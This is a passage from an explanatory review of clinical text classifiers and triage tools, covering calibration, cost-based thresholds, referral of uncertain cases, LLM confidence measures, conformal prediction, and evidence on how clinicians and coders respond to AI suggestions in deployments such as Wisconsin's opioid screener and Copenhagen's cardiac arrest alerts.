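Clinicians also differed greatly from one another. After adjusting for symptoms, age and other factors, Sexton and colleagues found that clinicians at the upper end of the usual range had about 16 times the odds of under-triaging a patient who was later admitted, compared with clinicians at the lower end. Developers could set up a classifier to treat the same message the same way every time, but it would then also repeat any mistake it made on that message.

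There is almost no comparable evidence for machine learning in primary care. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) searched for studies published up to November 2025 that had followed real patients using a triage tool. It found four, all of tools that used fixed rules. The review excluded retrospective studies and tests with invented cases, so the Medicaid study would not have qualified even if it had been published in time. Kaiser Permanente has nonetheless used machine learning to triage messages since 2023.

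The four studies are also hard to interpret. In the largest comparison, 877 patients in Finland used a symptom checker before a nurse assessed them. The tool's advice matched the nurse's level of urgency for only 54% of patients and was less urgent for 17%. The researchers counted most of the less urgent advice as safe, so they rated the tool's advice "safe" for 97.6% of patients. None of the studies assessed whether patients came to harm or whether the tools were less accurate for some groups of patients than for others.

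## Confidence scores, thresholds and referral to a person

The tools tested on Medicaid messages did poorly partly because their thresholds were badly set. Some flagged nearly every message and others almost none. To sensibly choose a threshold or decide which cases a person should see, a clinic has to know how likely the classifier is to be wrong at a given score.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that one in five messages scored 0.2 turns out to be urgent. In an invented example, a classifier gives each of 1,000 messages one of three scores.

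| Score | Messages | Urgent | Share urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 36 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 80 | 56 | 70% |

A reliability diagram plots the share of messages that are urgent against the score. The points lie on the diagonal if the classifier is calibrated. All three points here lie below it, so the classifier overstates the risk. Real scores take many values, so analysts usually group them into ten bins of equal width.

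The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and share, weighted by the number of messages in each bin:

ECE = 0.80 × |0.1 − 0.05| + 0.12 × |0.5 − 0.3| + 0.08 × |0.9 − 0.7| = 0.08

When a classifier chooses among several labels, researchers often compare the probability it gives the chosen label with how often that choice is right. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) does this for LLMs and also reports the average signed gap, which is positive when a model is overconfident.

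The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, which counts as 1 for an urgent message and 0 for any other. In the example, it is 0.090. Replacing the three confidence scores with the observed shares would reduce the ECE to zero but the Brier score only to 0.080, because the classifier would still separate urgent from other messages imperfectly. A low ECE does not show that a classifier can tell urgent messages from others. A program that gave every message a score of 0.132, the overall share of urgent ones, would also have an ECE of zero, but its Brier score would be 0.115.

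The Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE) can rank models in opposite order. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, which tested models on oral blistering diseases, Claude had the better Brier score (0.047, compared with 0.056 for Gemini), but Gemini had the better ECE (0.083, compared with 0.251 for Claude).

Developers can often repair the scores without retraining the model. Platt scaling converts a score p to log-odds, z = log(p / (1 − p)), and computes a new score:

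p′ = σ(a · z + b)

The developer fits a and b on labelled cases that the model was not trained on. With a = 0.86 and b = −0.9, the scores in the example become about 0.06, 0.29 and 0.73, close to the observed shares. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single adjustable number, T. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25. That suits a model whose scores are too extreme in both directions, but it would raise the scores of the 800 low-scoring messages, which are already too high. Neither method changes the order of the scores if a is positive, so neither helps a model that ranks messages badly.

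Recalibration may also work only at the institutions whose data were used to fit it. The model that estimates patients' consciousness from their notes was overconfident at high probabilities. Fernandes and colleagues recalibrated it using data from both of their institutions, which brought its predicted probabilities closer to the observed frequencies. But when they fitted the correction on Mass General Brigham data alone and applied it to MIMIC-3, the Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.23 to 0.24.

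Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident can also depend on the type of document. In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) had GPT-4.1 pick out and label medical terms. The model was mostly underconfident on official drug labels, which follow a standard format, and overconfident on chest X-ray reports.

### A threshold from costs

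Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed emergency, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If a message is urgent with probability p, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_FP, and leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of p · C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1/51, or about 2%. The developers in the Medicaid study used a factor of 25, which gives 3.8%. The common default of 0.5 is right only if both errors are equally bad. Coding researchers usually choose the threshold that maximises micro-F1, which doesn't reflect how bad each error is.

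Nobody knows the cost ratio exactly. If a clinic can only place it between 20 and 100, the threshold could be anywhere from 4.8% down to 1.0%. The formula also assumes that staff have time to read everything the classifier flags.

With such low thresholds, small errors in the probabilities can reverse the decision. Suppose 1,000 messages score 0.01 although 4% of them are urgent. The rule leaves them all unflagged and misses 40 urgent messages, which is as harmful as 2,000 false alarms. Flagging them all would have raised only 960. Suppose another 1,000 messages score 0.03 although only 0.5% are urgent. The rule flags them all and raises 995 false alarms. Leaving them unflagged would have missed 5 urgent messages, which is as harmful as 250 false alarms.

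The usual calibration check would miss this. Both groups fall into the lowest of ten bins, where the average score is 2% and the share of urgent messages is 2.25%. The ECE is 0.0025, which is almost perfect, yet the rule led to the worse action for both groups. A clinic has to check calibration close to its own threshold, and that takes many labelled messages. Even among 1,000 messages with a true urgency rate of 2%, the number of urgent ones can easily range from 11 to 29 by chance.

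Small projects have far less data. Ülgen, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Processing-Based Triage of Superficial Soft Tissue Ultrasound Reports*, trained a classifier on Turkish reports about lumps and swellings. It recognised 80% of the urgent reports in an internal test, but only four of the six urgent reports in a set of 39 from an earlier year. Lowering the threshold to miss fewer urgent reports led to more false alarms. The researchers recommend that clinicians review every report the model marks as non-urgent, so the model would not reduce how much they read.

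### Deciding some cases and referring the rest

In selective prediction, a system decides only the cases it is confident about and refers the others to a person. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* traces the idea to Chow's analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejected cases.

The cost rule also applies to referral. Suppose a system can send a patient straight to an emergency department, leave the message in the ordinary queue or ask a nurse. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, a missed emergency as 50 and the nurse's time as 0.2, asking the nurse has the lowest expected loss when 50p and 1 − p are both above 0.2, where p is the probability of an emergency. That is the case when p is between 0.4% and 80%. This assumes that the nurse always decides correctly. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*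 (2025), withholding doubtful predictions protected clinicians from wrong advice but led them to miss more true cases.

To test whether referral works, researchers sort the cases by confidence and plot the system's error rate on the cases it decides against the share of cases it decides. If the confidence measure is useful, the error rate is low when the system decides only the few cases with the highest confidence, and rises as it decides more. A flat curve means that referring cases at random would work just as well.

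*RadAnnotate* (2026) shows the trade-off between automation and label quality for software that labels findings in radiology reports. When the system labelled 90% of the reports automatically, its labels had a match score of 0.86 to 0.87. With stricter thresholds, it labelled 54 to 63% automatically and scored 0.91 to 0.92. The best strict set-up handled 140 of 255 reports, which cut manual work from 510 minutes to 230 at two minutes per report. Achieving that saving means leaving all 140 reports unchecked, even though some of their labels are wrong.

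The best measure of confidence differs between tasks. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues, 2025) compared many measures on a scale where 0 is random referral and 1 is perfect. Monte Carlo dropout runs the model several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. It did best at predicting deaths from MIMIC-3 notes (0.49) but worse than random on the 50 most common codes in MIMIC-4 (−0.04 to −0.23). The best measures for coding combined the model's doubt about the label with how unusual the text was, and reached 0.34. On outpatient records from a large European city, a measure of the same kind raised accuracy by 15% when the system referred the 40% of cases it was least sure about.

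A coding system can also refer individual codes in a note to a person and decide the rest itself. When Vazhentsev and colleagues rejected about 10% of the decisions, this worked much better than referring whole notes. At higher rejection rates, micro-F1 fell sharply. The codes' probabilities were poorly calibrated, so a shared threshold rejected too many correct assignments of some codes.

### Confidence measures for LLMs

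An LLM that answers "urgent" in words gives no score, so developers have to get one in another way. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) groups 27 methods into three families:

- Token probability is the probability that the model computed for the token it wrote. *Unlocking Historical Clinical Trial Data with ALIGN* (2024) turns medical coding into a multiple-choice question for this purpose, so that the model computes a probability for each candidate code.
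- Stated confidence is a number that the model writes when asked how sure it is.
- Repeated sampling puts the same question several times and measures how often the answers agree.

Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, tested how well such measures pick out errors. Six small open LLMs sorted published case reports into seven conditions. AUROC here is the chance that a wrong answer is rated less certain than a right one. The error rates differ even before referral because each measure requires a different way of questioning the model.

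| Measure | AUROC | Error rate, all cases | Error rate after referring the least certain 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.760 | 53.6% | 47.9% |
| Stated confidence | 0.695 | 46.4% | 40.1% |
| Agreement across eight rewordings | 0.694 | 48.0% | 42.5% |
| Repeated sampling | 0.584 | 23.3% | 21.1% |

Referring cases to a person helped little, whichever of these measures was used to select them. Repeated sampling gave the most accurate answers but was barely better than chance at showing which ones were wrong. A model that misreads a case the same way every time looks certain by this measure. The researchers also used a setting that makes an LLM's answers vary little, which probably weakened the measure further.

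In the new method, the LLM writes invented descriptions of each possible condition, and the software favours the condition whose descriptions most resemble the real case. This method reached an AUROC of 0.923. But in a test with one LLM, it scored 0.922, while a much simpler classifier scored 0.950. The simpler classifier compared the same numerical representations of the texts and used temperature scaling. Comparing texts therefore seems to account for most of the improvement.

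Token probability is not always a better confidence score than the confidence a model states. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, tested Qwen3-32B on four sets of non-clinical text. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.661, token probability 0.623 and repeated sampling 0.573, even though sampling required four times as much computation as a plain answer. On medical exam questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that token probability had a better Brier score than stated confidence for every model, but the scores for GPT-4o were close, at 0.09 for token probability and 0.10 for stated confidence. Some commercial services do not provide token probabilities.

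Stated confidence is also coarse. On one of the four sets, Qwen3-32B used only eight different values between 60% and 98%, and more than half of its answers came with exactly 95%. When the system rejected the least confident 23.6% of texts, its accuracy on the rest was 97.9%. To reach 98%, it had to reject 39.7%, because no threshold gave a rejection rate in between. Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities, which reduced the share rejected to reach 98% accuracy to 28.1%.

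Coarse confidence scores would make the cost rule useless. If an LLM never outputs more than 98% confidence that a message is not urgent, the implied probability of an emergency never falls below 2%, and a threshold of 1/51 (about 1.96%) would flag every message.

In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, an LLM predicted a complication of bleeding around the brain. Its stated confidence averaged about 74 out of 100 when it was right and 73 when it was wrong, and about a quarter of its high-confidence predictions were wrong. A model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its stated confidence can be trusted. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked third in accuracy and first in calibration.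 Larger models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series were better calibrated than smaller ones, so current LLMs may do better than most of those tested here.

Changing the prompt can also shift the scores, so a threshold chosen for one prompt may be wrong for another. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* found that a prompting method based on repeated sampling raised the models' measured confidence by 35% on descriptions of epileptic seizures.

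### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It does not require calibrated scores. Suppose a classifier assigns each discharge summary one main diagnosis:

1. The hospital sets aside 99 summaries with known diagnoses, which the classifier has not trained on. This is the calibration set.
2. For each summary, the software computes s = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct diagnosis. A high s means that the classifier did badly. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) calls this a common and natural choice of score.
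3. With n summaries and an accepted error rate α, the software sorts the scores and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For n = 99 and α = 0.1 this is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new summary, the set contains every diagnosis with 1 − p ≤ 0.85, meaning a probability of at least 0.15. If the classifier gives pneumonia 0.55, heart failure 0.30 and asthma 0.10, the set is pneumonia and heart failure.

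The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new summary comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right diagnosis. A poor classifier gets the same guarantee, but its sets are larger. Researchers call the share of sets that contain the right label "coverage".

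A hospital could let the software assign the diagnosis when its prediction set contains one label and ask a coder when it contains more. *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models* explores such sets as suggestions for human coders, with α = 0.1, meaning that at least 90% of sets should include the correct label. But that 90% applies to all sets together. If a fifth of the sets have several labels and always include the correct one, the single-label sets need to be right only 87.5% of the time to reach 90% overall.

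A related method aims to limit errors among the labels that the system accepts. Shrestha and Kim tried it on 100 chest X-ray reports, choosing a threshold so that no more than 10% of the accepted findings in the calibration data were wrong. Llama-4-Maverick and GPT-4.1 were about equally accurate, but the system referred 59.3% of GPT-4.1's findings and only 19.6% of Llama's. GPT-4.1's confidence predicted its errors less well. With a 5% target, the system referred every finding. When each type of finding had its own threshold, it referred every finding that the models had labelled as uncertain, even with the 10% target.

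On the test data, 13.0% of Llama's accepted findings and 12.4% of GPT-4.1's were wrong, so both exceeded the 10% target. The researchers had chosen the loosest threshold that met the target on the calibration data, with no margin for chance variation.

### Where the guarantee is weak

The 90% coverage is an average over calibration sets, but a hospital usually calibrates only once. With ten calibration cases, the threshold is the highest of the ten scores. If all ten come from the easiest 85% of cases, which has a probability of 0.85^10, or about 20%, coverage will be below 85%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) reports coverage below 85% in 19% of such calibrations on images of bowel tissue. With 200 calibration cases, the problem disappeared.

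It is also an average over labels. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), the sets for skin images met the overall target but included melanoma too rarely and ordinary moles more often than required. A similar problem arose when GPT-4.1 processed drug labels. Of the terms it extracted, 2.3% were wrong, so a single threshold with a 5% error target accepted every term, including those from the sections on use in children, where about a quarter were wrong.

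Class-conditional conformal prediction repeats the procedure for each label, using only calibration cases with that label. It needs at least nine cases per label for 90% coverage and at least 19 for 95%. With fewer, the required position lies beyond the end of the sorted list, and the label must be included in every set. Roughly 18,000 ICD codes occur fewer than 10 times in MIMIC-4, which is too few for nine calibration cases and even one training case, so the method could not rule out any of these codes for any patient.

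*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) measured this trade-off on photographs of 1,081 plant species, many of them rare, with a target of 90%.

| Method | Average labels per set | Species covered less than half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
| One threshold, probabilities divided by how common the species is | 2.57 | 180 |
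| Separate threshold for each species | 780 | 0 |

The method in the middle row guarantees 90% coverage only on average, and 180 species still have poor coverage, so it may be a weaker compromise than it appears.

Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, use the classifier's internal values to estimate a separate threshold for each label that has no calibration cases. On everyday images, this raised coverage of the worst-covered of these labels by 5.8 percentage points without enlarging the prediction sets. It brought no improvement on a collection of animal and plant photographs with many rare species. They also found that with fewer than about 35 test cases per label, no method can show an improvement, even one given the correct answers. For most ICD codes, a hospital could not tell whether such a correction had worked.

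Moving a model to another hospital breaks the assumption that old and new cases come from the same source. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that detect kidney disease from measurements. The target coverage was 90%, but actual coverage was 80 to 98% on the original data and 21 to 25% on a sample from MIMIC-4. Picking one of the two possible labels at random would be right half the time, so the two datasets must differ systematically. This is an extreme case, but a user could not have detected the drop in coverage from the output.

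A hospital can restore the overall guarantee by calibrating on a few hundred of its own labelled notes. A separate guarantee for each code requires far more notes. If a code applies to one note in 1,000, staff would have to label about 9,000 randomly chosen notes to find nine cases.

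## What clinicians and coders do with the output

Referring a case to a person removes an error only if that person sees the case and judges it correctly. Most of the systems described so far rely on a person to check the output. A coder approves the suggested codes, a doctor decides whether to call an addiction specialist, and a nurse reads the flagged message.

### Errors that review can reach

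In the invented inbox of 1,000 messages, the classifier flagged 40 of the 50 urgent messages and 95 others. Suppose a nurse reads only the flagged messages, recognises 90% of the urgent ones and dismisses 90% of the false alarms. The clinic then acts on 36 urgent messages and about 10 others. Precision has risen from 30% to 79%, but sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 72%, because the nurse never sees the 10 missed messages and wrongly dismisses four of the rest. When a person checks only what the classifier has flagged, the two sensitivities multiply:

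sensitivity of the process = sensitivity of the classifier × sensitivity of the reviewer on flagged cases

Even a perfect nurse could not raise the result above 80%.

A nurse who reads every message can catch urgent ones that the classifier misses. Suppose the nurse and the classifier would each find 80% of the urgent messages on their own, and the clinic acts if either considers a message urgent. If their mistakes were independent, the clinic would catch 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%, of the urgent messages. But a nurse who takes a missing flag as a sign that the message can wait will find fewer of the ones the classifier missed. If the nurse finds only 30% of those, the clinic catches 86% overall.

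Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated suggestion too much. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary information, from omission errors, in which a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. For example, a nurse who misses a problem because the software didn't flag it makes an omission error.

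Time pressure probably encourages both. A coder can check a suggested code by reading the passage that supports it, but has to read the whole record to find a code the software left out. Part of the time AI assistance saves may come from skipping that full reading. In Kaohsiung, the best model's suggestions lacked a quarter of the correct codes, and a coder who only checked the list would leave them out.

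Human checking works much better when the checker already knows what the text should say. According to *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper also warns that omissions are harder to spot than wrong text.

### How often people accept wrong suggestions

Few experiments have tested how people respond to a text classifier's labels, so most estimates come from related tasks. The closest is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, which PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarises. Twenty primary care physicians edited AI-written replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to the medical reference service epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the physicians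 failed to deal adequately with the errors.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a breast X-ray study by Dratsch and colleagues that gives the clearest estimate of the effect of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 images, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

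| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall, if 70% of suggestions are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is a calculation from the other two. If a share m of the suggestions is right, and people are correct in a share r of cases with right suggestions and w of cases with wrong ones, their overall accuracy is

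m · r + (1 − m) · w

In the second set of images, 28 of 40 suggestions (70%) were right. At that rate, someone who copied every suggestion would do better than the two less experienced groups. The study did not include readings without a suggestion, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have done on their own.

Training in the use of AI does not seem to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that gave a control group of physicians error-free advice from an LLM and a second group advice that included errors. The newsletter AI-Rx reports a diagnostic score of 84.9% in the control group and 14 percentage points lower in the second group. It attributes the difference to "AI exposure", but both groups had AI advice. Part of the difference may therefore come from the second group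 receiving less correct advice, rather than from being misled by the errors.

People sometimes follow advice even when they trust it less. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study whose participants, mostly nurses, trusted incorrect recommendations less on average than correct ones but still accepted half of them. It contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice when classifying images. Specialists doing a familiar task can more easily check a suggestion against their own judgement.

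People also ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some physicians access to an LLM and others only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians' median scores were 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In the formula, m was high but r was far below 100%, because many physicians did not use the good answers they could have had.

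Evidence from real consultations is less worrying but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some specialists received an AI's assessment before seeing the patient. The researchers trained a classifier to tell these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the AI, and it did little better than chance. They take this as compelling evidence that the doctors did not copy the AI's content. The result does make wholesale copying unlikely, but a doctor who occasionally accepted a wrong diagnosis from the AI could still write notes that the classifier couldn't tell apart from the others.

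### Opioid alerts in Wisconsin

The University of Wisconsin's opioid screener is one of the few clinical text classifiers with published results from routine use. Before the launch, the hospital interviewed five clinicians about the screener's alert. *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* describes how the developers then excluded certain patients and let clinicians refuse the recommended consultation. They later made the alert preselect a withdrawal assessment so clinicians could order it together with the consultation.

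*Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2024) compares March to October 2023, when the screener was running, with the same months of 2021 and 2022, when doctors requested consultations on their own initiative. The study covers 51,760 hospital stays and later appeared in *Nature Medicine*.

Addiction specialists saw 1.35% of patients before the screener was introduced and 1.51% while it was in use. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds ratio was 1.09, with a confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.28, so the true effect could be a small decrease or a moderate increase. The share of patients who received medication for opioid addiction went from 0.76% to 0.71%.

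The researchers set out to show only that the consultation rate would not fall by more than 0.5 percentage points. The rate started at 1.35%, so it could have fallen by more than a third and still stayed within that margin. Doctors could also keep requesting consultations without the alert, so a screener that everyone ignored would probably have passed this test.

Most clinicians dismissed the alert. It appeared 4,328 times in 157 hospital stays, with a median of 10 times per stay, and led directly to 34 consultations, or one for every 127 alerts. The other 233 consultations in those months (87%) came about in other ways.

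These numbers suggest alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to alerts because they see too many. But the alert appeared to any inpatient clinician who opened the chart, and it kept appearing until someone acted, so some of those who dismissed it were not responsible for the patient. Afshar and colleagues argue that most of the reasons for dismissal had nothing to do with the model's accuracy. However, clinicians gave no reason for about 91% of dismissals, and in 102 of the 355 cases where they did, they said the alert was inappropriate.

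The screener also flagged fewer patients than expected from earlier tests. The 157 stays amount to about 9 per 1,000, compared with 26 per 1,000 in validation elsewhere. At least 110 of the 267 consultations were for patients who never triggered an alert. In some of these cases, the doctor may have requested the consultation before the alert could appear. Afshar and colleagues did not measure how many patients with an opioid problem received neither an alert nor a consultation.

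The most favourable result was a fall in readmissions. Among patients who saw an addiction specialist, 7.9% returned to hospital within 30 days in 2023, compared with 13.7% in the earlier periods, and the adjusted odds were 47% lower. The University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health's *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment* describes this as comparing patients identified by the AI with patients referred by doctors. But the 2024 paper compares everyone who had a consultation in 2023 with everyone who had one in the earlier periods.

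This makes it hard to attribute the improvement to the screener. Afshar and colleagues estimate that it prevented 15.6 readmissions, but at the earlier rate, the 34 patients whose consultations came from the alert would have had only about five in total. Repeated alerts may have reminded doctors to address addiction in other ways. It is at least as plausible that the mix of patients changed, since fewer of those the specialists saw in 2023 had alcohol misuse (22%, down from 32%) or liver disease (5%, down from 11%). The researchers adjusted for a general score of other illnesses, but that may not fully correct for these differences.

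Readmissions among all inpatients did not change, but this is weak evidence either way, because 16 fewer readmissions would be hard to detect among roughly 2,500. The estimated cost of $6,801 per readmission avoided depends on the same doubtful attribution and excludes the $355,700 spent on development and launch. *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management* nevertheless finds stronger evidence for AI-assisted screening in opioid addiction than in alcohol or cannabis use disorders.

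### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

A randomised trial avoids the problem of comparing different years. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports such a trial of software used on emergency calls in Copenhagen. The software transcribed each call, and a classifier updated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the software did not explain its predictions.

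When the classifier flagged a possible cardiac arrest, the software randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. After exclusions, 654 of the 5,242 randomised calls concerned confirmed arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them with the alert (296 of 318) and 90.5% without it (304 of 336), a difference that could easily be chance. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. On average, dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared and 22 seconds after a suppressed alert would have appeared, so the alert seems to have had almost no effect on timing.

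Across the 169,049 calls it processed, the classifier itself detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while the dispatchers detected 77.5%. But only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' suspicions. There were four or five false alerts for every true one, so dispatchers had some reason to doubt them.

Following every alert might still have been worthwhile. Dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests across the two groups and sent 1,519 more emergency ambulances, or 28 for each additional arrest recognised. That would have increased the total number of ambulances sent by 2.7%. Blomberg and colleagues think they should have given the dispatchers more training, and also recommend making the alerts more precise.

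The trial had little chance of detecting the effect it was designed to find. The researchers planned for an improvement of 10 percentage points, based on the difference between the model and the dispatchers in earlier calls. In the trial, dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of arrests, so alerts could improve recognition by at most 9.5 points. A benefit of a few points remains possible. Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts they saw and applied what they learned to calls without alerts, which would make the groups more alike.

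The rate without alerts was high because the trial included only calls that the classifier had flagged, and these were probably easier to recognise. Dispatchers missed about 250 of the 1,110 arrests in all processed calls, but only 54 of the missed arrests were among the 654 calls in the analysis. The classifier also failed to flag many of the others.

### Coders and suggested codes

Coders have more time than dispatchers and can look up the evidence, so AI suggestions should help them more. In the trials, the suggestions consistently made coding faster, but their effect on accuracy was less clear.

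In *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025), 15 coders from Norway and Sweden coded 20 Swedish discharge summaries, half of them with suggestions from a tool for digestive diseases. The tool reduced the median coding time on long notes by a reported 46%. Accuracy was 67% with the tool and 62% without it on long notes, and 70% and 60% on short ones, but neither difference was statistically significant.

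An imbalance between the two groups may have exaggerated the time saved. Six of the nine coders who worked on the long notes without the tool were Norwegian, compared with one of the six who used it. Norwegians may read Swedish notes more slowly. When the groups switched for the short notes, the mostly Norwegian group had the tool but was no faster than the other group.

In the Kaohsiung trial, Dai and colleagues found that coders worked faster with all three models than without AI. PubMedGPT-2 saved the most time, although its F1 on the trial's summaries was only 0.53, compared with 0.75 for a basic version of BioMistral. Even a model with an F1 of 0.22 saved time, so faster coding is a poor sign that the suggestions are good. Practice may explain part of the time saved. The share of summaries coded with AI rose from 37% in October to 91% in December, so much of the manual coding took place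 early in the trial, when coders had had less practice.

Heirman, Kolh and Ittoo (*AI vs Human Coding in DRG Severity*) compared human coding with a commercial AI system on 18,515 stays at a university hospital in Liège, Belgium, in 2025. Both sets of codes led to the same payment group in 10,312 stays (56%). The researchers then selected 2,563 stays in which the AI's codes indicated a more severe illness, and 25 professional coders checked whether the additional diagnoses were real.

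Heirman and colleagues report that many of the diagnoses the AI coded were valid, and conclude that human coding alone is incomplete and AI coding alone is unreliable. They do not give the share that were valid, which a hospital would need to judge either claim. They estimate that the AI's codes would justify 15% more capacity, or 7.67 beds, under Belgium's hospital financing system.

Reviewing only the stays where the AI assigned a higher severity than the coders did can reveal diagnoses that the coders missed, but not those that the AI missed. It also gives the hospital more chances to correct its codes upward than downward, and the hospital has a financial incentive to code upward. Heirman and colleagues report no similar review of stays where the AI assigned a lower severity, or where the AI and the coders agreed but could both have been wrong.

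### Designs meant to help reviewers

An interface can highlight the words a classifier used to assign a label. This should help most when the highlighted text is the evidence for the label, since a coder who sees "pneumonia" highlighted in "no evidence of pneumonia" can reject the code at once. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI when its output is hard to verify, which is another reason to show the source text.

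In *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification*, Chen describes an interface for hospital incident reports that shows the two most likely categories and the words that influenced each prediction. The classifier chose the right category for 95 of 126 reports, and the explanations showed that it sometimes relied on arbitrary words. A reviewer who notices this has a reason to distrust the label, but Chen evaluated the classifier, not whether the explanations help reviewers make better decisions.

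Experiments with explanations have been less encouraging. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians, whose diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when the AI advising them had a systematic bias. Showing them image-based explanations made no significant difference. Highlighted text may be easier to check than a highlighted area of an image, but coders in Kaohsiung rated the one model that highlighted key terms less favourably than BioMistral. The highlighting model was also the least accurate of the three, so the trial cannot separate the effect of highlighting from that of bad suggestions. Highlighting also does not reveal a diagnosis that the classifier overlooked.

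To find the cases a classifier missed, someone has to read the messages it didn't flag. In the invented inbox, the 865 unflagged messages include 10 urgent ones. A nurse who reads a random tenth of the unflagged messages will, on average, find one urgent message and miss the other nine. A second model can make the search more efficient. Clinicians used one with the mental health chatbot Ash to find 80 cases that the safety classifier had missed. But two models trained on similar text may miss the same cases.

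Hospitals can also have a coder code the record without help before software lists the differences, so that the suggestions cannot influence the first reading. The Liège comparison shows that this can uncover missed diagnoses, although a fair check would cover both the codes that only the software assigned and the codes that only the coder assigned. The hospital would lose most of the time that showing suggestions from the start would save.

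To limit alerts, a hospital can raise the threshold, show each alert only to the responsible team or stop repeating it. At the Wisconsin hospital, sending one alert per flagged stay would have reduced the total from 4,328 to 157. Afshar and colleagues argue that the repetition kept addiction treatment in clinicians' minds. Nobody knows how many of the 34 consultations would have happened with only one alert per stay. The hospital could find out by randomly assigning flagged patients to single or repeated alerts.

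Raising the threshold has a more predictable drawback, because it removes true alerts along with false ones. *From model failure to system harm* also describes selectively withholding AI recommendations, which reduced automation bias. But the earlier experiment with withheld predictions showed that clinicians who receive less advice can miss more true cases.

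## Testing before use and monitoring afterwards

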